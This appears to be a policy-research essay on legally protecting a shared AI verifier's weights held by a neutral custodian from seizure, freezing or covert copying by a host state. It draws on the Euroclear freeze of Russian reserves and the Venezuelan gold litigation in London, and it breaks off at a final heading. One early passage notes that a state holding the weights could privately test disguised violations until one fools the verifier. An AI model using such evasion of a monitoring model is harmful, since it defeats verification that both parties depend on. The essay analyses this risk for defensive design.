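# Host-state seizure and legal inviolability of AI weights held by a neutral custodian

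## What the custodian would hold and what a host state could do

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in a file. Anyone with a readable copy can run or alter the model. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have suggested that rival states could use an AI model they both trust, called a verifier, to check each other's compliance. If neither state will leave the verifier's weights with the other, they can deposit the file with a custodian, a neutral body that holds it for both.

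The custodian's servers must be in some country, the host state, which has courts, police, licensing offices and an intelligence service. It is an open question how far law can protect the weights from the host and from other states able to put pressure on the custodian. No states are known to have deposited weights with a neutral custodian, so most of the evidence comes from other things that states have left in foreign hands, such as currency reserves, gold, archives, government data and reactor fuel.

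Interest in the tools is growing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools, says that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support ways of deliberately pacing frontier AI.

### Why rivals would share a verifier

An inspector who confirms that a state is keeping an AI agreement will usually learn things the state wants to hide, because training data, code and finished models are commercial and military secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

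An AI model could ease the tradeoff, because it can read a secret and report only a verdict. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and a short list of permitted outputs. For example, if a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customer data carelessly, the model sees the code and the database and can answer only "YES" or "NO". The model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task, it must keep no memory of what it has read, and nothing may leave the system except through the agreed channel. Human inspectors can't meet the memory condition because, as Harack and colleagues point out, one can verifiably wipe a computer but not a person. They mention an extreme remedy, years of living and working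 in isolation, which seems unworkable to them in most cases.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine a jointly built "evaluations bot" that would run repeated experiments on a rival's model with direct access to its weights, work that neither side would let the other's staff do. They say this would require AI systems that are competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate.

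A state with its own copy of the verifier could privately test disguised violations on it until one got through. Shumailov and colleagues raise this worry about open models in general, since an adversary who has the weights can construct deceptive inputs offline. The verifier is therefore a poor fit for the sharing arrangement in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025). The paper stresses that anyone can copy a model endlessly at no cost, and both countries would get their own version of each product of the joint laboratory, whose location it does not specify. Leaving the only copy of the verifier with one rival would be worse still for the other, because the holder could also tamper with it or switch it off. The risk of private testing also arises if a state keeps a copy when the two sides train the model, since it would then have no need to steal one later.

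Experience with shared hardware supports the same conclusion. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a forum post on AI treaties, notes that decades of US–Russian arms control talks never produced a chip design that both sides trusted, although each was content to trust its own.

It is less certain that two rivals would accept a neutral custodian. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. They argue that rivals find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. Still, a bilateral deal between the US and China that put a third party in charge would depart from usual practice.

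### What the custodian would do

Storage is the easy part, because the custodian could keep the weights encrypted and leave the keys with the depositors, the states that placed the weights there. A host that seized only the encrypted file could not read it. Harack and colleagues describe hardware at the edge of a data centre that encrypts all outgoing data using keys from both sides, and a variant that adds keys for neutral parties.

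The custodian would also have to prove that the file has not changed. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if even one number in the file does. Each depositor keeps the original hash and compares it with a new hash of the stored file. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an early scheme that uses hashes to check how a state trained its models. The state under inspection delivers its files to a neutral cluster of computers, the inspecting side delivers only the hashes, and the cluster runs the agreed tests and reports whether the state has passed. A trusted third party would maintain the cluster or, if no such party exists, the two sides would oversee it together. A matching hash cannot show whether someone has copied the file.

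The weights are least protected while the model is running, because the chips must work on decrypted numbers. The standard defence is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields its contents from the machine's operator and can attest to outsiders which program it is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that puts generative models inside such environments so that several parties can verify the same computation.

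The hardware protections may not hold against a government. Shumailov and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips lack the memory confidentiality that ordinary processors offer, and that full attestation is impractical unless the weights are public, which is a problem for a verifier whose weights must stay secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also warns that the confidentiality features of recent chips are unlikely to withstand every state. Harack and colleagues add that physical access might let a state extract data or insert code that changes how the system behaves. The host state has the easiest physical access, so depositors would be relying on its legal promises where the technical protections are weakest.

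They would also have to decide when and to whom the custodian may release a copy, and what happens to the file if the agreement collapses.

### Neutral data centres in the published proposals

Several groups have proposed places where this work could happen, mostly in a few lines. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say engineers still have to build small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres in a single bullet point. Scher and Thiergart want a mutually trusted data centre where one state could re-run part of another's declared computations, though they say this would be hard to achieve. They also suggest confining a model's weights to a small number of monitored sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device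 on the network lines that captures traffic for later verification. This reduces what the parties must trust inside an ordinary data centre, but the verification still needs a site that both sides accept.

Harack and colleagues go furthest, proposing a neutral data centre in a state not strongly aligned with either side. Both sides would verify and monitor the hardware, and nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. They acknowledge that the host can always seize the site by force and that, even where foreigners control the building, it can limit which equipment and people reach it and monitor the signals that come out. In response, each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines unilaterally. Having several facilities in different countries would stop any one host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown.

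They conclude that hosting gives a state little power, if any. This is plausible for the facility they mainly have in mind, because a state's secrets are there only for a check, after which the operators verifiably delete them. It is less convincing for a custodian, because the verifier's weights would stay for years and every check under the agreement would depend on them.

None of these proposals analyses what the host's law would allow its government to do, or which treaty would restrain it. Harack and colleagues leave such challenges to "political nuance beyond the scope of this report". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. Under its draft treaty, states would hand over copies of models trained under monitoring, including finished ones, whenever a new technical body asked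 for them. The body could come to hold weights from many states, yet the article that founds it names no seat and grants no immunities. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on AI agents that obey treaties, addresses the separate problems of state responsibility and treaty interpretation.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) comes closest to addressing the question, though it concerns American infrastructure abroad rather than weights deposited by rivals. It warns that host governments may have lawful powers to compel companies to disclose data or alter operations, but leaves a country-by-country survey of those powers to later papers in the series.

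### The host's means of interference

A host can harm the depositors in three ways: they can lose the use of the weights (access), someone else can obtain a copy (secrecy), or someone can alter the weights (integrity), for instance so that the verifier overlooks one state's violations. The table lists the host's measures roughly in order of force.

| Measure | What it would mean for weights | Harm |
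|---|---|---|
| Refusing a licence | The host denies a permit to operate the data centre, or to send a copy abroad | Access |
| Freezing | A ministry or court forbids the custodian to run, release or move the file | Access |
| Compelling staff | The host orders employees to surrender keys, change the system or stop work, and to keep quiet about it | Any of the three |
| Ordering disclosure | A court or agency requires the custodian to hand over a readable copy | Secrecy |
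| Covert copying | An intelligence service takes a copy through a hack, a hardware tap or an insider | Secrecy, and integrity if the intruder also tampers |
| Entering and seizing | Police or soldiers take the building and the machines | Access at once; secrecy and integrity if they can read the weights |

Lawyers distinguish a freeze from a confiscation. A freeze stops the owner from using or moving an asset, but the owner keeps title. The European Union has frozen (in its term, "immobilised") Russian central bank reserves at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. Confiscation takes title permanently, as when the United States in March 2003 confiscated Iraqi state funds that it had frozen since 1990. Title matters much less for weights, because a host state that wants the model needs a readable copy but not ownership, and a freeze alone halts verification for as long as it lasts.

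The amount of force a host uses is also a poor predictor of the damage. Covert copying involves no visible force but may do the most lasting harm. A refused licence or a freeze is hard to hide from the depositors, who can protest, and the host can lift it the next day. These milder measures are therefore well suited to bargaining, and Brookings warns of this kind of leverage in diplomatic disputes.

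### Weights compared with gold and money

Copying the weights, unlike stealing gold from a vault, leaves the original in place with the same hash, so the depositors may never find out. The copy is also easy to carry. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, about the capacity of a laptop's disk.

Copying weights is also harder to remedy than seizing gold or money. A court can order a state to return gold or to release money with interest, but a state that has copied weights can return the disk and keep a copy. No inspection could establish that it has deleted every copy. The depositors could limit the loss by training a new verifier, though tricks that fool one model often work on similar ones.

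Copying also helps the depositors. Unlike gold bars, weights can be backed up, and a second set in another country protects against a freeze, a fire or an attack. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, and Brookings observes that no agreement with a host can guarantee physical safety. However, each new site is another place from which someone can steal the file, and it falls under another country's law. Backups also make the right to wipe more usable, because a depositor that erases a threatened site before the host acts keeps the secret and loses only one copy.

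Depositors can restore the integrity of the weights by using a hash to detect an altered file and a backup to replace it, as long as they check before they rely on a verdict and can trust the machine that reports the hash. Only a loss of secrecy can both go undetected and be permanent. Disputes over reserves and gold are therefore good evidence about access but little evidence about secrecy. Archives and state data are closer comparisons for secrecy.

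### Legal protections against the host

Immunity protects its holder from courts and from measures such as attachment (a court's hold on property to satisfy a claim) or confiscation. In 2016, a US appeals court ruled that victims of Haiti's cholera epidemic could not sue the United Nations because the organization is immune. A custodian with the same status could resist a court order to freeze or disclose the weights.

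Inviolability requires a host state not to enter, search or interfere with a place, such as an embassy, and to protect it against others. After militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that Iran had broken its obligations, at first by failing to protect the building. United Nations law would determine whether weights share the inviolability of international organizations' archives.

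A custodian gets such protections mainly through a host agreement, a treaty in which the host state grants them to an organization. Where the treaty covers the organization's seat, lawyers call it a headquarters agreement. The best-known example is the 1947 agreement between the United Nations and the United States on the UN headquarters in New York. States have made similar treaties for data embassies, which are servers in one country that hold another state's data under protections modelled on those of an embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg signed one in 2017. Partners of the law firm Baker Botts explain in Bloomberg Law that data embassies need a separate treaty because the general treaties on diplomatic premises cover traditional missions, their staff and their communications, and relying on them for servers would be risky.

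ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* summarises what the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain think such a treaty should settle, including immunities, disputes, access rights and disclosure to the host or to third parties. The Forum also warns that these arrangements fail when the governments behind them lack continuity between political cycles. Immunity protects against court orders, and inviolability protects against entry and, on paper, covert copying. Neither by itself obliges the host to license the data centre or to let a copy leave the country, so an agreement for weights would also need the depositors to write in both duties.

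## Russian central bank reserves frozen at Euroclear

Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion that Russia's central bank, the Bank of Russia, kept abroad. This was close to half of its reserves. The Belgian securities depository Euroclear held most of the EU share. Almost five years later, after several changes in EU law and lawsuits in Moscow, Belgium and Luxembourg, the money is still at Euroclear.

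### How the order reached the money

Central banks keep reserves to support their currency and pay for imports in a crisis, and they hold much of them as foreign government bonds. A modern bond is an entry in an electronic register. A securities depository keeps the records, collects interest and repayments, and passes them on to the owners. Euroclear, a depository in Brussels, does this in many currencies, so a client can hold euro, sterling and yen bonds in one place, where Belgian and EU law can reach all of them. *Confiscation of immobilised Russian sovereign assets*, a European Parliament briefing by Caprile, Peters and Melo Almeida, puts the assets frozen in the EU at about €210 billion. A smaller part is at Clearstream, another depository in Luxembourg.

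The Council of the European Union, through which EU governments legislate, published *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022) on 28 February, four days after the invasion. One paragraph prohibited transactions related to the management of the Bank of Russia's reserves and assets, including transactions with anyone acting on the bank's behalf. EU regulations bind companies in every member state directly, so the prohibition applied to Euroclear without a Belgian law or a court order. Euroclear froze the assets by ceasing to carry out the bank's instructions. The regulation took effect on the day it was published, which left the bank no time to move anything. National authorities could allow an exception only where financial stability strictly required it.

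The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Australia and Switzerland took similar measures. The Bank for International Settlements, a Basel-based bank for central banks, suspended Russia's access to its services. Exact totals are uncertain because governments publish little about what they hold. The reserves Russia could still use were mostly Chinese yuan and gold in its own vaults.

As the bonds at Euroclear matured, the governments that had issued them repaid the money, but Euroclear could not pass it on, so cash accumulated. *Ukraine Reparations Loan* (2025), a legal analysis that argues for using the money, reports that about €176 billion of the €193 billion there was cash by 2025. In place of the matured bonds, which Euroclear had held in safekeeping, the Bank of Russia now had a claim on Euroclear for repayment, like a bank depositor. The EU later relied on that difference.

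### Whether a freeze breaches central bank immunity

Customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, protects state property abroad, and central bank reserves have some of the strongest protection. A 2004 UN convention puts these rules in writing but has not entered into force. Many states also have their own statutes. Belgium's judicial code, for example, shields foreign central banks' assets from attachment by creditors, which helps Euroclear attract central banks as clients.

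Lawyers disagree about whether a freeze affects this immunity at all. Some say it doesn't, because immunity restrains courts. The convention's articles on attachment cover measures connected with court proceedings, but governments ordered the 2022 freeze and no creditor had sued. The bank also kept title to its assets. Other lawyers argue that the rule is meant to stop one state from coercing another through its property, and that a freeze prevents the owner from spending its money whether a minister or a judge orders it.

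The Bank of Russia sides with the opponents and has sued the Council over the later, open-ended version of the freeze. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI describes the case in *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026). The bank argues that the EU violated the immunity of states and their central banks, the inviolability of property and the right of access to a court. No international court has decided whether immunity covers a freeze of this kind.

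If it does, the governments can fall back on the law of countermeasures, which lets a state temporarily break an obligation to make another state stop a wrong. The UN's International Law Commission said in 2001 that such a measure must be proportionate, allow the state to resume the obligation as far as possible, and end once the wrongdoer complies. A freeze meets these conditions fairly well, because the owner can get the money back.

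It is less clear whether EU states may take countermeasures, because Ukraine is the injured state but the money is in Belgium. Supporters argue that every state owes all others a duty not to commit aggression, so any of them may respond. Critics reply, as Caprile and colleagues record, that international law does not support countermeasures by states that are not injured. The International Law Commission left the question open.

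Confiscation faces the same objection and a further one, that it is permanent and irreversible. *Ukraine Reparations Loan* nonetheless cites an opinion by eleven scholars and practitioners, including Harold Koh of Yale and Philippe Sands of University College London, to support the view that even outright seizure and transfer to Ukraine would be lawful. One argument for this view is that the money would be part payment of what Russia already owes. The Ukrainian government, the World Bank, the European Commission and the UN estimated the cost of reconstruction at $524 billion at the end of 2024, far more than the frozen sum. But Russia has not accepted the debt, and no court whose rulings bind it has set the amount.

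Caprile and colleagues list two other possible grounds for confiscation: collective self-defence, and action by the UN General Assembly in place of a blocked Security Council. Self-defence might not cover measures that involve no force, and invoking it could imply that the confiscating states consider themselves at war with Russia. The General Assembly would probably not reach the required two-thirds majority. Most of the states concerned would also have to change their laws. Legal support is therefore much stronger for the freeze than for confiscation, and the EU designed each later step so that it could deny confiscating anything.

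### From six-month renewals to an open-ended ban

The EU first used the income from the reserves. Euroclear invested the trapped cash and had earned more than €14 billion on it by mid-2025. In February 2024 the EU required depositories to set such earnings aside, and later that year the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and use the earnings to repay the loans. The Council reasoned that the ordinary rules do not oblige a depository to hand this income to the client, so it was never Russia's and immunity did not protect it. But the income exists only because the freeze prevents Russia's central bank from withdrawing its cash.

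The freeze depended on sanctions that all 27 member states had to renew every six months. A single government could have released the money by vetoing a renewal. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that this worry became prominent when the EU discussed lending against the assets, because a veto would have forced their return to Russia. Hungary was the most likely to veto.

The EU solved the problem by changing the legal basis for the freeze. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), adopted on 12 December 2025 under Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibited any transfer of the Bank of Russia's assets. Article 122(1) covers economic emergencies, and measures under it need only a qualified majority, meaning 55% of member states with 65% of the population. NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025) reported that the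 EU's ambassadors approved the text by a "very clear majority".

The Council describes the ban as temporary, reversible and under periodic review. It expects to lift the ban when Russia has ended the war, has paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild, and no longer poses a serious risk to EU economies. Even then, the Council must pass an amendment proposed by the Commission, the EU's executive. The freeze now continues until a majority of governments agrees to end it, whereas under the sanctions rules it would have lapsed unless every government agreed to keep it.

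The change also guarded against an ally, the United States, which had backed a draft peace plan that dealt with unfreezing the funds. Interfax-Ukraine reported that the regulation keeps the assets out of any talks held without European approval.

It is disputed whether Article 122 is a valid legal basis for the measure. In the preamble, the Council justifies it on economic grounds, saying that the war cut growth and cost member states more than €365 billion in energy support, and that any money Russia recovered would fund more war and sabotage. *From Security to Economics* (2025), a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the measure is mainly foreign policy and so exceeds the EU's treaty powers for economic emergencies. This objection has merit, since most of the economic harm the Council describes follows from Russia's conduct of the war, which is a matter for foreign policy.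 But the EU's courts will have to decide, and they often leave governments wide discretion in a crisis.

### The loan that Belgium resisted

The open-ended ban was the first half of a larger plan. On 3 December 2025, the Commission proposed a "reparations loan" of up to €210 billion. Euroclear and other institutions would exchange the frozen Russian cash they held for bonds issued by the Commission, which would lend the cash to Ukraine. Ukraine would have to repay only if Russia paid reparations or Ukraine broke certain political conditions. Because the Bank of Russia would keep its full claim on Euroclear, supporters called the plan a swap of cash for bonds, in which the Bank of Russia could lose money only if the EU defaulted.

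Belgium asked who would pay if a court or tribunal ordered Euroclear to return the money while the cash was in Ukraine. The Commission offered layers of guarantees, but *Ukraine Reparations Loan* acknowledges that the member states' guarantees were voluntary and that the guarantee from the EU budget needed unanimous approval. Given those terms, Belgium's fear of having to pay was reasonable, even if such an order was unlikely. Its prime minister, Bart De Wever, had earlier warned that outright confiscation would amount to "an act of war".

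The core of the plan needed only a qualified majority, so the other member states could have outvoted Belgium. Instead, EU leaders shelved the plan at their December summit and agreed on a conventional loan of €90 billion.

The proposal to use the frozen assets to support Ukraine returned in 2026. On 24 August an unnamed senior official told The Brussels Times that the earlier obstacles remained (*EU: No visible appetite to reopen Russian assets issue*, 2026). Euronews published *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026) three days later. The sum at Euroclear was growing by then, and *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (Powers, 2026) puts it at €204 billion for September. Powers also reports that a Euroclear director told a parliamentary hearing on 19 November that none of the suggestions so far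 showed how to support Ukraine while protecting financial stability.

In an interview that the Russian newspaper Kommersant summarised in *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026), Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said that no amount of capital would let the company survive a unilateral confiscation or forced transfer of the Russian money, which makes up more than 80% of its balance sheet. She said the shareholders, including the Belgian state, would have to step in first.

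Some proposals would take the money away from the custodian. In August 2025, EU foreign ministers discussed moving the cash into separate escrow accounts without changing its owner, and Euroclear's management regarded this as equivalent to expropriation. In November 2026, Fenin and Sechkin (2026) reported in the Russian daily Izvestia that the assets might go to an international organization to get round Belgium's objections (*Замороженные активы РФ могут передать из Euroclear международной организации*). They relied on one unnamed European source, so the idea may not have much backing. By 3 December 2026, the Dutch foreign ministry had acknowledged that EU members had made no progress on using the assets, according to Fenin (2026) in *Вести счеты*.

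### The lawsuits

The Bank of Russia first sued Euroclear in Russia, filing its claim on 12 December 2025, the day the Council adopted the open-ended ban. It filed in Moscow's Arbitrazh Court, which is an ordinary commercial court despite its name. According to *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, the court awarded nearly €200 billion in damages on 15 May 2026, allowed immediate enforcement on 26 May and issued a writ on 2 June.

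Colliander (2026) reported in *Euroclear förlorar i rysk domstol* that Euroclear lost its appeal in July and refused to pay. On 22 October a higher court left the award in place after a closed hearing, according to Kommersant's *Суд отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд по иску ЦБ* (2026). Others are suing Euroclear too. The Moscow Times' *Russian Firm Wins $194M Lawsuit Against Euroclear in Moscow* (2026) reports that a little-known financial company won damages in July.

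EU courts are very unlikely to enforce the award. Euroclear's risk is in Russia, where it and its clients have assets, and in other countries whose courts might recognise a Russian judgment. The award is roughly the sum that Euroclear already owes the bank and would have to release if the freeze ended. Euroclear could therefore have to pay twice unless a court set one debt against the other.

Euroclear has tried to close off these routes. In June 2026 it sued the Bank of Russia in a Belgian court to block the Moscow ruling (The Moscow Times, *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court*, 2026). The EU helped with a regulation of 23 July that restricts recognition of Russian judgments. The Bank of Russia challenged that regulation before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg on 15 September. The bank calls the regulation direct interference in the Belgian case and objects that its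 restrictions extend to enforcement outside the EU.

The Russian central bank's main case in Luxembourg, T-150/26, dates from March 2026 and challenges the open-ended ban. The bank makes arguments about immunity and property, and also argues that the Council used a majority vote to evade the unanimity that sanctions require. Some European legal scholars object to the vote on much the same grounds. RAPSI reported in October that the court had let twelve member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief intervene in support of the Council, over the bank's objection that they had nothing new to add. Belgium, which hosts Euroclear, is not one of the twelve states.

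The bank's decision to sue in Luxembourg contradicted a prediction in *Ukraine Reparations Loan*, which had taken the Moscow filing as a sign that the bank was reluctant to appear before any neutral court. Winning might not free the money, because the 2022 transaction ban would still apply for as long as member states renewed it.

On 9 September 2026 the General Court dismissed a Hungarian challenge to aid for Ukraine from the frozen assets. It ruled that it had no jurisdiction over decisions under the EU's common foreign and security policy, according to Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungarian bid to block frozen Russian asset aid* (2026). The judgment settles little about whether the EU may use the income. It should not decide the Bank of Russia's case either, because the Council chose an economic legal basis for the open-ended ban, and the court can normally review economic measures. No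 judgment in either of the bank's Luxembourg cases is known as of early December 2026.

### Switzerland's neutrality

Belgium belongs to the EU and NATO, so Russia had little reason to expect it to stay out of the conflict. Switzerland is a fairer test of what neutrality offers a depositor. It belongs to neither and has treated neutrality as constitutional law since 1848. Yet it froze Russian central bank assets within days of the invasion and, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, "largely adopted the EU's sanctions".

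The Swiss government understands neutrality as staying out of wars and military alliances, so it considers itself free to join economic sanctions against a state that has broken international law. Opponents collected enough signatures for a referendum on a stricter rule. Their initiative would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on states at war, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions.

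On 27 September 2026, every canton and more than 70% of voters rejected the initiative to tighten Switzerland's constitutional neutrality. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that the country remained neutral and would keep deciding on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

The Swiss government interprets its neutrality policy "case by case" when a crisis comes, and it owes no particular outcome to a state that has left property in the country. The failed initiative would have helped a depositor only in part, because it covered states at war and a dispute over an AI agreement might not involve a war. Voters could also have repealed it later. A depositor that wants a firm commitment from a neutral host would need a treaty.

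### Consequences for a custodian of weights

Russia had spread its reserves over several countries and currencies, but this did not protect them because the host countries acted together. Backup copies of an AI model's weights would be similarly exposed if every host belonged to one bloc, which is a reason to choose hosts from different alliances. The gold that Russia kept at home stayed safe, but the depositors of a shared verifier cannot keep a copy at home.

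European law and politics have protected the Bank of Russia's title fairly well. After almost five years nobody has confiscated the principal, and Belgium has fought hard to prevent it. But Belgium was defending Euroclear and its own budget, and it never objected as forcefully to the freeze. AI weights would need stronger protection against freezes than against confiscation, because access to them matters more than title. Defenders of the 2022 freeze argue that immunity restrains only courts. If they are right, ordinary immunity would not protect a custodian from a ministerial order. The host agreement would have to prohibit freezes explicitly, whichever branch of government orders them.

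A time limit on emergency restrictions would protect the depositors less than it seems to. The EU freeze had one, but when a veto threatened the next renewal, the governments switched to a legal basis that had no time limit. The depositors should therefore put any limit in the treaty, where the host cannot change it alone. The treaty should end any emergency restriction on a fixed date unless the depositors agree to extend it.

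The EU left Russia's deposit at Euroclear alone but decided that the income from it belonged to someone else. A host state could similarly claim what a verifier produces while insisting that it had not touched the weights. This output includes verdicts, logs of what the verifier has read and perhaps smaller models that the custodian's staff train on its outputs. The logs might contain the secrets that the depositors built the system to protect, so the agreement should give everything derived from the weights the same protection as the weights themselves.

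Euroclear obeyed the law of the place where it operates, and its client won an award against it nearly as large as the deposit. A custodian of weights could also have to choose between obeying its host state and obeying a depositor's courts. To reduce this risk, depositors could promise in advance to bring claims only before an agreed international tribunal, and the custodian could avoid keeping money or equipment in depositors' countries, where national courts might seize it.

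Countermeasures would be harder to justify against a shared verifier than against Russia's reserves. International law allows them only against the state that committed the wrong, and they do not excuse a breach of the host's obligations to others. Russia alone owned its reserves, but freezing a verifier that belonged to two rivals would also injure the one that had done nothing wrong. Copying the weights would also be hard to defend as a countermeasure, because it cannot be undone. It would be safer for the host to keep the system running but refuse entry to the offending state's inspectors and stop sending that state the results.

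## Venezuelan gold at the Bank of England

Venezuela lost the use of 31 tonnes of gold in London because rival leaders each claimed the right to instruct the Bank of England and the Bank would not choose between them. This took no order like the regulation the EU needed to stop Russia from using its reserves. English courts have given five main judgments on the dispute since 2020. As of early December 2026, there is no report that the Bank has released the gold.

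### One central bank, two boards

The Bank of England stores gold for dozens of countries. Venezuela deposited its 31 tonnes there in 2008, according to the CNN report *Why Venezuela can’t access $4 billion in gold* (Padinger). The gold is valued at about $1.95 billion in the English judgments. *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (Martinez, 2026) put it at roughly $4 billion in October 2026.

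Both sides accept that the gold belongs to the Central Bank of Venezuela, and the Bank of England's contract obliges it to follow its customer's instructions. But a central bank acts through its board, and Venezuela's had two rival boards, each claiming authority to give those instructions.

The split began with the presidential election of May 2018. Nicolás Maduro claimed to have won, but the British government considered the election deeply flawed. In June, Maduro appointed a new president of the central bank. The National Assembly, where the opposition had claimed victory in 2015, declared the appointment unconstitutional. The Supreme Tribunal of Justice, Venezuela's highest court, then declared the Assembly's resolution unconstitutional.

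In January 2019 the Assembly's president, Juan Guaidó, announced that Maduro had usurped the presidency and that the constitution made Guaidó interim president. The British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, recognised him on 4 February "until credible presidential elections can be held". In July Guaidó appointed his own board to manage the central bank's reserves abroad, and the tribunal annulled the appointment a week later. The English judges called the two bodies the Maduro Board and the Guaidó Board. The Guaidó Board did not claim control over the central bank's assets inside Venezuela, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2020).

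Venezuela began trying to withdraw gold in late 2018, before there was a second board, and the Bank did not hand it over. Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026) dates the refusal to 2018, while Diario Panorama's *Venezuela exigió al Banco de Inglaterra la devolución de 31 toneladas* (2026) dates it to 2019. The Bank had some reason for caution, since the Assembly had already rejected Maduro's choice of central bank president. Politics may also have mattered. John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, wrote in his 2020 memoir that Hunt had been glad to help Washington by freezing Venezuelan gold at the Bank. In court, however, the Bank relied only on the conflicting instructions it had received.

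### The first three judgments

The litigation began over a smaller sum, about $120 million that Deutsche Bank owed Venezuela's central bank under a gold swap. In a gold swap, one side exchanges gold for cash and later reverses the exchange. Deutsche Bank received conflicting instructions about the payment, so in May 2019 it asked the High Court to appoint receivers, neutral caretakers who would hold the money until the dispute was resolved.

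A year later the Maduro Board sued the Bank of England for ignoring its instructions and asked for a fast hearing because of the pandemic. The Bank responded with a stakeholder application, a procedure for someone holding property that several people claim. The holder takes no side and asks the court whom to obey, to avoid having to pay twice.

In February 2020 a judge wrote to the foreign secretary asking whom Britain recognised as Venezuela's head of state and head of government. A Foreign Office director replied, quoting Hunt's statement and confirming that it still stood. The High Court then took two preliminary issues, to be decided before the rest of the case: whom Britain had recognised, and whether an English court could examine the validity of Guaidó's appointments under Venezuelan law.

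Mr Justice Teare decided both issues for the Guaidó Board in July 2020, but the Court of Appeal reversed him in October. The appeal judges noted that Britain still had an ambassador accredited to Maduro and had refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative in London. They thought Britain might regard Guaidó as the rightful president (de jure) while accepting Maduro as president in fact (de facto). In the 1930s it had similarly recognised both the Ethiopian emperor and the Italians who had occupied his country. The court wanted someone to ask the Foreign Office again.

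The UK Supreme Court overturned that ruling on 20 December 2021 in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”*. Lord Lloyd-Jones, writing for all five judges, held that Hunt's statement was clear and that recognising Guaidó as president necessarily meant not recognising Maduro. He also held that the Court of Appeal should not have looked beyond the statement to Britain's diplomatic dealings, because English courts may not infer recognition from conduct. The foreign secretary had intervened in the case, and his lawyer told the judges that Britain recognised "one President and one President only".

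### How the statement reached the vault

The one-voice doctrine requires British courts to accept what the government says about whom it recognises as a foreign state, government or head of state. Lord Atkin gave the classic reason in 1939: "Our state cannot speak with two voices on such a matter". One of the earliest cases, *City of Berne v Bank of England* (1804), arose out of the Swiss Revolution and concerned the same custodian. Lord Eldon said in that case that a court could not take notice of a foreign government that Britain had not recognised.

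Britain announced in 1980 that it would recognise states but no longer governments, so its courts usually have no ministerial statement on recognition to follow and decide for themselves, on the facts, whether a body is the government. Ministers kept the right to make exceptions, however, and used it to recognise Guaidó.

Recognition alone did not give Guaidó's appointees control of the gold, because the Maduro Board argued that even a genuine interim president had no power to appoint them. The Guaidó Board answered with the doctrine of foreign act of state. Under the relevant rule, as the UK Supreme Court formulated it, English courts will not judge whether a foreign government's executive act on its own territory was lawful under its own law. Exceptions include commercial acts and grave violations of human rights.

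The Maduro Board objected that the rule covered only seizures of property, and that Guaidó had made these appointments to control assets in London. Lord Lloyd-Jones rejected both arguments. In 1848, courts had applied the rule to an appointment when a deposed Duke of Brunswick challenged the choice of a guardian for his property. Guaidó had issued the decrees in Caracas and they concerned a Venezuelan institution, so it did not matter that their effects reached London.

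Together, the two doctrines meant that the foreign secretary's statement determined who could instruct the Bank. The court had to treat Guaidó as president, so it could not question his choice of board.

The Maduro Board's one remaining argument was that Venezuela's own courts had annulled the appointments. An English judge who followed such a ruling would not be interfering in Venezuelan affairs. Lord Lloyd-Jones compared this to respecting a US Supreme Court ruling against an American president. He therefore sent the case back to the High Court to consider the tribunal's judgments. However, English courts could not give effect to a judgment to the extent that it relied on the view that Guaidó was not president, because that would contradict the British government.

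### Winning without getting the gold

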